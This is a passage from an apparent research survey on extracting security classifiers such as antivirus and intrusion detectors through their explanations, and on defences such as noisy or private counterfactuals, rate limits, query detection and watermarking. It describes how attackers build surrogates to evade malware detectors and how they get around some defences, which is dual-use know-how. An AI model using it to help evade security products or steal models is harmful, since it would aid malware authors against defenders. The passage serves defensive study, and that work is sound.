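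A later experiment by Rigaki and Garcia supports this reading. They used the surrogates to prepare malware that might get past the products, and did the same with the three public classifiers, which had not been trained on the products' outputs. The public classifiers were about as useful as the surrogates. Rigaki and Garcia conclude that high agreement and a good ROC curve don't guarantee that a surrogate will help with evasion.

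### Reconstructing an explanation from hard labels

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover why an antivirus product flags a file, which a surrogate that imitates only the product's verdicts doesn't show. Their system, AVHunter, attacks 11 antivirus products that return only hard labels. For each product, it trains a neural network to predict the product's verdict on a file and map the bytes on which that verdict depends.

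To create training data for the maps, Yang and colleagues observed how each product's answer changed across different versions of the same malicious file. In about 93% of the files they tested, the detection depended on fewer than 20 bytes, although a file could be as large as a megabyte. They checked the method on ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program whose signatures anyone can read. When they could locate the signature a file had triggered, the bytes they had found overlapped it in 97% of cases. The method therefore seems to find bytes that the program really uses to detect malware, at least when a detection depends on a compact pattern.

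Across the 11 products, the trained networks agreed with the target's verdict on 97.43% of files on average and marked 85.07% of the truly decisive regions, a measure called recall. A network that marked the whole file would have 100% recall, so recall has to be considered together with how much of the file the network marks. The study also concentrates on files with few decisive bytes, which are probably the easier ones.

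The map resembles a feature-importance explanation with bytes as the features, although the product never provided one. It also contains a counterfactual, since the product would have passed the file if those bytes had been different. In the classification by Oksuz and colleagues, this is an attacker-derived explanation, so the marginal leakage is zero.

The attacker can manage without explanations, but he needs many more queries. Building the dataset took an average of 67 queries per file. If that average applies to each product separately, the roughly 100,000 malicious training files required about 6.7 million queries per product, compared with the 4,000 that Rigaki and Garcia allowed. If a product identified the decisive bytes with every alarm, the attacker would need only about 100,000 queries.

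The agreement figure is weaker evidence of copying than the maps are. The test set was almost evenly split between malicious and harmless files, so a surrogate that always gave the same answer would have scored only about 50%. However, the published pseudocode labels each training file with its true class instead of the product's answer. If the real code does the same, the network could reach high agreement just by being a good malware detector, since accurate detectors agree on most files. It couldn't learn the decisive regions from those labels, because true classes contain no information about which bytes a particular product relies on.

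The copies also aged slowly. Over seven months, while the companies kept updating their products, agreement fell by only 1.59%.

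## Why extraction of security classifiers is little studied

The extraction attacks on spam filters and malware detectors in the previous section did not use explanations. Oksuz and colleagues found thirteen studies of explanation-based extraction, and only one, Kuppa and Le-Khac's experiment on an intrusion detector, targets a security classifier. Of the others, five copy image classifiers, six copy models of tabular data such as loan applications, and one copies graph networks.

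The count may be missing a few security studies because Oksuz and colleagues didn't use the fixed search and screening procedure of a systematic review. In a search that ran to 2 August 2026, they started with papers they already had and added more from earlier surveys and targeted checks.

Surveys by security researchers show the same gap. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers for *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* and chose 75 to represent the field. Of the seven studies they discuss that use explanations offensively, only Kuppa and Le-Khac's copies a model. The others expose training data, plant backdoors or mislead a model. In *Position*, a paper on the problems of explaining malware detectors, Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) give the same experiment as their only example of extraction. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for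 Malware Hunting*, Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues (2023) reviewed work from 2016 to 2023, and their section on attacks covers evading detectors and falsifying explanations.

All three surveys predate 2025, and they aren't fully independent because Li and Gadyatskaya draw on Nadeem and colleagues. Still, together with the later count, they make it unlikely that a large literature has gone unnoticed.

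Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, ran six attacks on the explanations of models that detect phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. All six try to change the explanation without changing the prediction, and none extracts the model. In one, the attacker retrains an intrusion detector so that LIME gives less weight to failed logins. The feature's average importance fell from 0.35 to 0.14, moving it from first place to third. This attack and three others hide a feature's importance and are meant for insiders, such as a dishonest developer or auditor, who usually have the model already and don't need to extract it.

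Neither Nadeem and colleagues nor Li and Gadyatskaya say why extraction gets so little attention. The reasons here are therefore inferences, though published work documents some of the facts behind them.

### Evasion as the goal

Security researchers usually want to know whether a malicious file or connection can get past a detector. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024) describes an attacker who trains a substitute model, finds its most important features, and uses them to disguise traffic from the real detector. The substitute is only a tool for evasion, so a paper like this can report how much traffic got through without measuring fidelity. Sánchez Collado's smart-grid dissertation fits the same pattern and gives no fidelity for its surrogate.

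An evasion rate doesn't show how good the copy was. Saqib and colleagues discuss work by Rosenberg and others in which explanation methods picked out similar important features in different malware classifiers. Because detectors share weaknesses, malware disguised using a poor copy can still evade the original. This fits Rigaki and Garcia's finding that public classifiers helped with evasion about as much as surrogates did.

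An explanation can also make copying the classifier unnecessary. A spammer who receives a counterfactual for a blocked message has less reason to train a surrogate.

Attackers also have less motive to steal security classifiers. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that using fewer queries is especially valuable when a service charges for each one. Antivirus products are usually sold by subscription, so a customer pays nothing extra for another scan.

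The focus on evasion probably explains why fidelity figures are scarce, but not why researchers who do measure agreement with a detector, such as Ali and Eshete or Rigaki and Garcia, leave explanations out.

### What security products reveal

Studies of extracting security classifiers may leave out explanations because many products don't offer any. The antivirus products in the previous section returned only a verdict. Detectors that do provide explanations mostly show them to the defender. In the survey by Nadeem and colleagues, 58% of the studies aim to help people who use a model's output, often analysts deciding which alarms to pursue. One dashboard shows analysts an approximate path through the model's decision and a list of important features, but an intruder who sends traffic from outside the network doesn't see it.

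This separation isn't reliable, however. An attacker can often buy the product and see whatever its customers see. Nadeem and colleagues also found 17 studies that don't specify who their explanations are for. Some prototypes explain their verdicts to the general public. They show phone users which permissions or network activity made an app look malicious, or mark the logo that made a web page look like phishing.

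Some working systems also publish the reasons for their decisions. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, can list in a message's headers which rules matched and how many points each one added, which is close to a feature-importance explanation. Nobody needs to extract SpamAssassin, because its code is public, but a commercial filter could expose its reasons in the same way, as Proofpoint's headers exposed its scores. Public malware sandboxes, which run a submitted file in isolation and record what it does, publish reports of the behaviour they flagged as suspicious.

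Sandbox reports reveal less about a model than they seem to. Suppose a report shows that a program contacted an unfamiliar server and changed a startup setting. An attacker who wrote the program already knew both facts, and the report doesn't show him how much either one contributed to the verdict or whether removing one would change it.

Saqib and colleagues rank explanations of malware verdicts by how informative they are to an analyst, from heat maps at the bottom to the relevant parts of the program's code at the top. The order could be almost the reverse for an attacker trying to extract the model, because a heat map made from gradients contains numbers that the attacker can train a surrogate to match, whereas a description of a malicious function may reveal very little about the model.

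Hard labels are a poor reason to neglect security classifiers, because explanations tend to add more information when predictions reveal less, as the lender example showed. If a detector returns only a label and a precise explanation, the explanation probably leaks much more about the model than the label would alone.

### Turning features back into files and traffic

An attacker can query a loan model with any income, but he usually has to give a malware detector an actual file, and changing one feature of that file may affect others or break the program. Saqib and colleagues note that adding one wrong call to the operating system can crash the program. Li and Gadyatskaya similarly note that people trying to strengthen detectors need expert knowledge to tell which features someone could change without damaging the malicious part.

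Two of the attacks that Mia and Pritom tested had this problem. Both alter the input to change its explanation. One gave some malware features values far above their normal range. The other produced web addresses with a fractional number of characters. It failed on three of the four datasets and succeeded only 8% of the time on the fourth.

Extraction is less demanding than evasion, though. An intruder can't use a program that crashes, but a scanner that reads the file without running it can still classify it, which gives the attacker another labelled example.

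Someone copying a detector may not need a file for the counterfactuals he receives. Nadeem and colleagues trained a detector on CTU-13, a public dataset of ordinary and botnet traffic. It gave one harmless connection a 65% probability of being malicious. When they moved the connection's start time back four weeks, the detector gave it a 94% probability of being benign. An intruder couldn't use such a counterfactual, because he can't send traffic in the past. But someone copying the detector could add it to his training data, where it would help the surrogate reproduce the target's reliance on the date.

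The need for real inputs therefore hinders some attacks more than others. The method of Aïvodji and colleagues needs only ordinary inputs, so it could work on a detector with little change. DualCF and the tree reconstruction attack would need a file or connection with the exact features they query, unless the service accepts lists of features directly.

This is probably a serious obstacle to recovering a malware detector exactly, but it is less of an obstacle to training a surrogate. Rigaki and Garcia's attacker avoided it by choosing from files he already had, and Saqib and colleagues cite methods that add harmless calls to a program without breaking it.

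### Mixed systems and commercial targets

Commercial products often combine a model with signatures and with information from the vendor's servers, such as how many other customers have the same file. An explanation of the model then covers only some of the product's decisions. Suppose a product raises 100 alarms, 60 because of signatures and 40 because of its model, and attaches SHAP scores from the model to all of them. Sixty of those explanations describe a model that didn't raise the alarm. An attacker who trains a surrogate on both the verdicts and the scores would get conflicting information, whereas an attacker who uses only the verdicts can imitate the whole product.

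A mixed design could therefore reduce how much explanations help an attacker, but it doesn't prevent copying. Rigaki and Garcia showed this by building surrogates of complete antivirus products. They kept those products offline, so their results don't cover products that depend on the vendor's servers.

Legal risk and the difficulty of reproducing results may also discourage researchers, but both affect extraction from verdicts just as much, and researchers have studied that anyway. Software licences often restrict reverse engineering, and a company might object to a published copy of its detector. Results on commercial products are hard to reproduce because vendors constantly update the products. Rigaki and Garcia also identify theirs only as AV1 to AV4, so another team couldn't easily test the same ones.

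They also largely disappear if researchers train the target detector themselves. Mia and Pritom already had public data, trained models, and SHAP and LIME running on them. To measure marginal leakage, they would only have had to train surrogates with and without the explanations and compare their fidelity.

The choice of dataset would matter, as the accuracy of two of their models shows:

| Dataset | Records | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
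|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | 235,795 | 99.12% | 99.64% |
| Malware | 216,352 | 90.73% | 97.14% |
| Network intrusions | 9,537 | 74.56% | 86.83% |
| Fraudulent shops | 1,140 | 88.30% | 90.35% |

An attacker who labeled every phishing site correctly would agree with the boosted trees on 99.64% of them, so explanations could add at most 0.36 points of fidelity. On the intrusion data, they could add up to about 13 points. Logistic regression would be a poor target on any of these datasets if the service returned exact probabilities, because none has more than about 30 features after processing, so a few dozen queries would recover the model. Boosted trees for intrusion detection that return only hard labels would be a more informative test.

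Very accurate detectors may be another reason for the lack of published results. When every competent model gives nearly the same answers on a dataset, an extraction experiment reveals little, and researchers may not bother to publish it.

### How much the gap matters

Researchers may be neglecting a real risk. Nadeem and colleagues call explanations that protect privacy an urgent subject for research, and Li and Gadyatskaya describe defences against attacks that use explanations as "markedly underdeveloped". Interest in explanations is also growing quickly. Nadeem and colleagues found 42 articles on explainability, learning and cybersecurity in Google Scholar for 2015 and more than 2,600 for 2021.

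A copy is also more useful to the attacker than a single explanation, because he can test any number of files on it without the vendor noticing. If explanations reduce the queries he needs, he is more likely to finish the copy before anyone detects him. The only direct evidence for this in a security setting is the experiment by Kuppa and Le-Khac, which lacked the controls to show how much the counterfactuals contributed.

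The opposite view is that predictions already leak so much about a model that explanations hardly matter. AVHunter and earlier efforts to copy detectors succeeded without explanations, and on ordinary tabular data CUTPURSE did better on average than an attack that used LIME. Many detectors also run on the customer's own computer, where an attacker can scan as many files as he has time for. Explanations mainly help by reducing the number of queries he needs, which matters much less when he can run so many.

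Explanations of security models may also be poor training data for a surrogate. Nadeem and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on 140 connections from CTU-13 and measured a 25.5% disagreement rate over the three most important features. LIME gave every feature a very low weight for almost all the connections. Li and Gadyatskaya report that several other explanation methods are unstable on malware, so their results can change between runs or between similar files. A surrogate trained to match such explanations would partly learn noise, although an attacker could reduce the noise by averaging repeated answers.

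SHAP and LIME measure different things, so either may still be useful to an attacker when they disagree. As the lender example showed, exact SHAP scores for two applicants can reveal a linear model's weights, regardless of the LIME scores for those applicants.

For products that run on the customer's computer, the second view has better support. It is less convincing for a cloud service that limits queries and returns only verdicts with precise scores or counterfactuals attached. An attacker there has few other ways to learn about the model, and each explanation could save many queries. The practical importance of the gap depends on how many vendors run such a service. We can't tell this from the surveys of explainable security because they mainly cover research prototypes.

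## Defences and what they cost

A provider can protect its model by restricting who gets its explanations, changing the explanations, or changing the predictions that go with them. It can also mark explanations so that it can later recognise a stolen copy of the model. Zhao and colleagues describe the available defences as fragmented, with a difficult trade-off between protecting the model and keeping the service useful.

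Suppose an intrusion detector raises an alarm when a machine has 20 or more failed logins in an hour. It flags a machine with 50, and the explanation gives the nearest counterfactual, which is that 19 failed logins would not have raised the alarm. The analyst learns from this how far the machine was from normal, and would lose that information if a defence withheld the explanation to keep an attacker from learning the threshold.

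### Noise on counterfactuals

Kuppa and Le-Khac tested noise as a defence for their intrusion detector. The surrogate was 95.6% accurate without noise and 87.4% accurate when the service added random noise to the counterfactuals. When the service combined random noise with class-level adversarial noise, accuracy fell to 18.22%. (The 95.6% doesn't match the 93.54% in their main extraction experiment, so the two tests probably used different settings.)

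Random noise moves each counterfactual by a different amount. The analyst might see 16 failed logins instead of 19, which is true but overstates the change needed, or 23, which is false because 23 would still raise an alarm. Adversarial noise is calculated to mislead a model, and "class-level" normally means that every example of a class gets the same shift. A surrogate can then learn to recognise the shift instead of the traffic, and it fails on ordinary connections, which don't have it. This would explain the collapse in accuracy.

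An attacker who suspects random noise can average it out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 logins, the average of 100 noisy answers will usually be within 0.6 of the true value of 19. The defender can give the same noisy answer whenever a query is repeated, but the attacker can vary the query instead, because machines with 50, 51 and 52 failed logins all have the same counterfactual. Averaging doesn't remove a constant shift, but the attacker can submit the returned counterfactual as a new query and get its correct label.

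The 18.22% suggests that the attacker in the test did none of this. If the detector gives only two answers, he could reverse the surrogate's predictions and be right about 82% of the time. He could also ignore the counterfactuals and use KnockoffNets, which reached 78.91% in the main experiment. The noise still removes much of the explanations' benefit, but an attacker who adapts would probably not end up with a useless surrogate.

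Noise changed the accuracy of the data-free image attack by Yan and colleagues by at most 0.65 points. Oksuz and colleagues describe the perturbation as FGSM-style, meaning it moved every value by the same small amount in the direction that increased a chosen error. The difference from counterfactual attacks may come from how each attack uses explanations. A noisy counterfactual is a bad training example, whereas a noisy saliency map affects only one part of the training loss, so the surrogate can still learn from correct predictions.

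### Differentially private counterfactuals

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect what a service releases. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, a private training procedure $M$ satisfies

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible results. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the result is almost equally likely with or without any particular record.

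Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, applied this to a neural network that generates counterfactuals. In each training step, they shortened any record's gradient $g_i$ that was longer than 1, then added random noise. For a batch of $B$ records, the update uses

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|)}+3\xi\right)$$

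where $\xi$ is standard normal noise. The generator can't learn much from any single record, and its counterfactuals resemble the training data less closely.

The attacker sent up to 1,000 random inputs and trained a small network by distillation. The table shows its fidelity as the number of queries increased:

| Dataset | No counterfactuals | Private counterfactuals | Ordinary counterfactuals |
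|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 57–79% | 60–83% | 82% with 50 queries |
| Card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% | 90% with 100 queries |
| California housing | 59–75% | 59–68% | 4 points above no counterfactuals at 1,000 queries |

On the credit data, the defence mainly delayed the attacker. Private counterfactuals eventually gave about the same fidelity as ordinary ones gave with 50 queries. On the housing data, attacks that used private counterfactuals did worse than attacks that used none, so an attacker who compared the two would ignore the counterfactuals and reach 75% fidelity.

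Card fraud is the closest of the three tasks to security. Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions in the public dataset are fraudulent, so a surrogate that never reported fraud should score over 99%. The test therefore presumably used a different proportion of fraudulent transactions.

The privacy guarantee protects training records, not the model, a distinction Oksuz and colleagues also make. If a lender sets its model's weights by hand, without using any customer records, its counterfactuals are perfectly private, but a single exact one can still reveal the whole decision boundary. The reduction in fidelity must therefore come from the private counterfactuals being less informative, which also makes them less useful to customers.

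Ezzeddine and colleagues measure a counterfactual's usefulness by how far it shifts the prediction, how realistic it looks and how much it changes the input. They write in their abstract that privacy reduces quality, but in their conclusion they call the remaining quality acceptable. For the login alarm, a private counterfactual might give 8 failed logins instead of 19. The alarm would indeed not go off at 8, but the analyst would think the machine was much further from normal than it was.

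### True explanations that reveal less

A service can also hide part of a rule without giving a false explanation. Faithful Defense, the method in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, does this for models made of if-then rules, including decision trees. Its explanations include conditions that are true of the query but that the model didn't need.

For the login alarm, the service could report "20 or more failed logins, at night, from a new address". Every machine that fits this description does raise an alarm, but so do many others. If $e_{\text{base}}$ is the real rule and $e_{\text{add}}$ the extra conditions, the method solves

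$$\min_{e_{\text{add}}}\;\text{supp}(e_{\text{base}}\cup e_{\text{add}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad |e_{\text{add}}|\le l$$

where supp counts the training records that fit the explanation and $l$ limits its length. Suppose 1,000 records satisfy the real rule, 300 of them at night, 400 from new addresses and 50 both. Adding both conditions reduces what the explanation covers from 1,000 records to 50.

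Finding the best set of conditions is computationally hard in general, but adding the most restrictive condition at each step excludes at least 63% as many records as the best set would. The service also reuses an earlier explanation if it fits a new query, so the attacker can't collect several versions of the same rule.

According to the paper, the method protected models against three attack strategies. One works much like AUTOLYCUS but ranks features by how often past explanations mention them. However, an attacker who knows about the extra conditions could test them individually. If a machine with 50 failed logins still raises an alarm at noon, the night-time condition was unnecessary. Each test needs only one hard label, so the rule takes more queries to discover but isn't permanently hidden.

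The analyst can no longer tell which conditions matter. Someone who reads the explanation might conclude that daytime logins are safe, or waste time investigating the new address. The paper proposes a notice that there may be other reasons for the decision, but the analyst still wouldn't know which of the listed conditions were unnecessary.

### Predictions that resist distillation

A surrogate can learn a lot from the probabilities a model gives to the classes it didn't choose. Antidistillation sampling, first proposed for language models, changes the output to make it less useful as training data. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts the method to image classifiers and adds a guarantee that the most likely class never changes.

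The provider trains a small model to stand in for the attacker's surrogate. It makes two copies of this model, one slightly worse and one slightly better, and compares the probabilities they give to each class. Classes that the worse copy favours get a higher harm score $\Delta_k$, and the service raises their probabilities:

$$\hat p_k \propto p_k\,e^{\lambda\Delta_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the original probability of class $k$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. The service lowers $\lambda$ for any input on which the most likely class would otherwise change. A made-up connection shows the effect:

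| Class | Original probability | Harm score | Returned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 0 | 46% |
| Port scan | 8% | 1 | 10% |
| Botnet | 2% | 4 | 44% |

At a strength of 1, "botnet" would become more probable than "harmless", so the service lowers it to 0.94. A surrogate trained on the returned probabilities would learn that this harmless connection closely resembles botnet traffic.

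The defence lowered surrogate accuracy by 17.4 points on CIFAR-100, 29.6 on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, another set of photographs. The unmodified method would have had to lower the target model's own accuracy by 27.5 points to reduce the surrogate's as much on CIFAR-100. Ullah and Khojasteh point out that a provider whose model loses a point of accuracy for every point the surrogate loses might as well deploy a worse model.

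But an attacker can avoid nearly all of this damage by keeping the predicted classes (hard labels) and discarding the probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a surrogate trained on hard labels did 17.1 points better than one trained on the altered probabilities. If the settings were the same as for the 17.4-point loss, the attacker loses only 0.3 points to the defence. On CIFAR-10, the attacker loses nothing. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that the defence removes only the advantage that probabilities have over hard labels.

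They also say that it does not harm users at all, which is true only for users who look only at the top class. Security analysts often work through alarms in order of probability, and products set thresholds on scores to control false alarms. An analyst shown a 44% chance of a botnet would waste time on a connection that the detector had scored as almost certainly harmless. The defence would also have less to distort in a detector with only two classes, because such a detector returns only one independent probability.

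Altering predictions does not protect explanations either. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test of MemGuard, which changes probabilities to hide whether a record was in the training data. Attacks that used the explanations still scored 0.872 to 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similarly, if a service returned ADS-C's probabilities with accurate gradients, attackers could use the gradients to extract the model.

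### Rate limits and query detection

Rate limits can make an attack like MEGEX, which needs millions of queries, impractical from one account. They don't stop an attack that needs only 50 counterfactuals, or one that recovers a linear model from a single counterfactual. Limits are therefore least effective where explanations are most informative. They also restrict analysts, who may need thousands of verdicts in a day during a large incident.

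A provider can look for suspicious patterns in queries as well as high volume. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each query is from the nearest earlier query in the same predicted class. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes small, regular changes to known inputs produces a different distribution, which triggers a warning.

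A short attack may finish before the pattern is clear, and an attacker who sends realistic inputs may never produce one. Ullah and Khojasteh raise this second problem for such detectors in general, because the detectors assume that an attacker's queries look unusual. An attacker can also spread queries across accounts. In one case they cite, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude language models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily stay under a per-customer limit.

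Honest security customers also send unusual queries. An analyst studying a malware family may submit dozens of nearly identical files, much as an attacker would when searching for the decision boundary. Because attackers are rare, even a good detector of suspicious queries would mostly flag honest customers. With 10 attackers among 10,000 customers, a detector that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 9 attackers and about 100 honest customers. Automatically suspending flagged accounts could leave an analyst without the product during an incident.

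### Releasing fewer explanations

A lender can block DualCF by explaining only refusals and loses little by doing so, although Wang and colleagues note that counterfactuals for good outcomes can show people what to avoid.

The same restriction works less well for an intrusion detector. Analysts mostly want explanations of alarms, so the service would keep releasing the counterfactuals that are most useful to an intruder. Attacks such as clamping, which are designed for one-sided counterfactuals, would still work.

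Withholding all explanations doesn't stop an attacker who can derive them from predictions, and he could often estimate LIME's bin edges just as well from his own data. But deriving an explanation can take many queries. Kuppa and Le-Khac's experiment used 130 calls per counterfactual. At that rate, an attacker limited to 1,000 requests a day could derive about seven counterfactuals a day, compared with 1,000 if the service supplied them. He could instead use those requests to find about 100 boundary points by binary search. Withholding explanations is therefore much more effective when the service also limits queries, which it can't easily do when the detector runs on the attacker's own computer.

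Lenders often can't withhold explanations. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* cites the American consumer-finance regulator's position that anyone refused credit is legally entitled to a specific explanation. A security company can restrict explanations to its customers' analysts, but this doesn't stop an attacker who is also a customer. Oksuz and colleagues also recommend treating stored explanation reports as sensitive data, with restricted access, encryption, deletion dates and logs of who read them. These controls leave the analyst with the full explanation but may make it harder to share with an outside investigator.

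### Watermarked counterfactuals

Watermarking is meant to prove that someone copied the model. The provider makes small changes to its counterfactuals according to a secret pattern. A surrogate trained on them may pick up the pattern, and the provider can test a suspected copy for it.

Suppose the provider prepares 100 pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they contain the pattern. An unrelated model should give the marked input the higher score in about 50 pairs. If the suspect does so in 65, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is

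$$\sum_{k=65}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{100}\approx 0.002$$

This is good evidence of copying if the provider tests only one suspect model. If it tests 1,000 unrelated models, about two will do as well by chance, so the provider would need a stricter threshold.

The analyst loses little if the changes are small. For the login alarm, the service might return 18 instead of 19. But a subtle watermark is also easier to remove. An attacker could add noise to the counterfactuals, or replace the surrogate with a second one trained on the first one's predictions for ordinary inputs. A provider would have to test the watermark against both attacks before relying on it.

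Watermarks provide evidence after a theft, as Ullah and Khojasteh note, but do not hinder the attacker. The provider also has to be able to query the suspected copy. This is realistic when a competitor sells a stolen model as a service, but a malware author would keep his surrogate on his own computer, where the provider could not test it.
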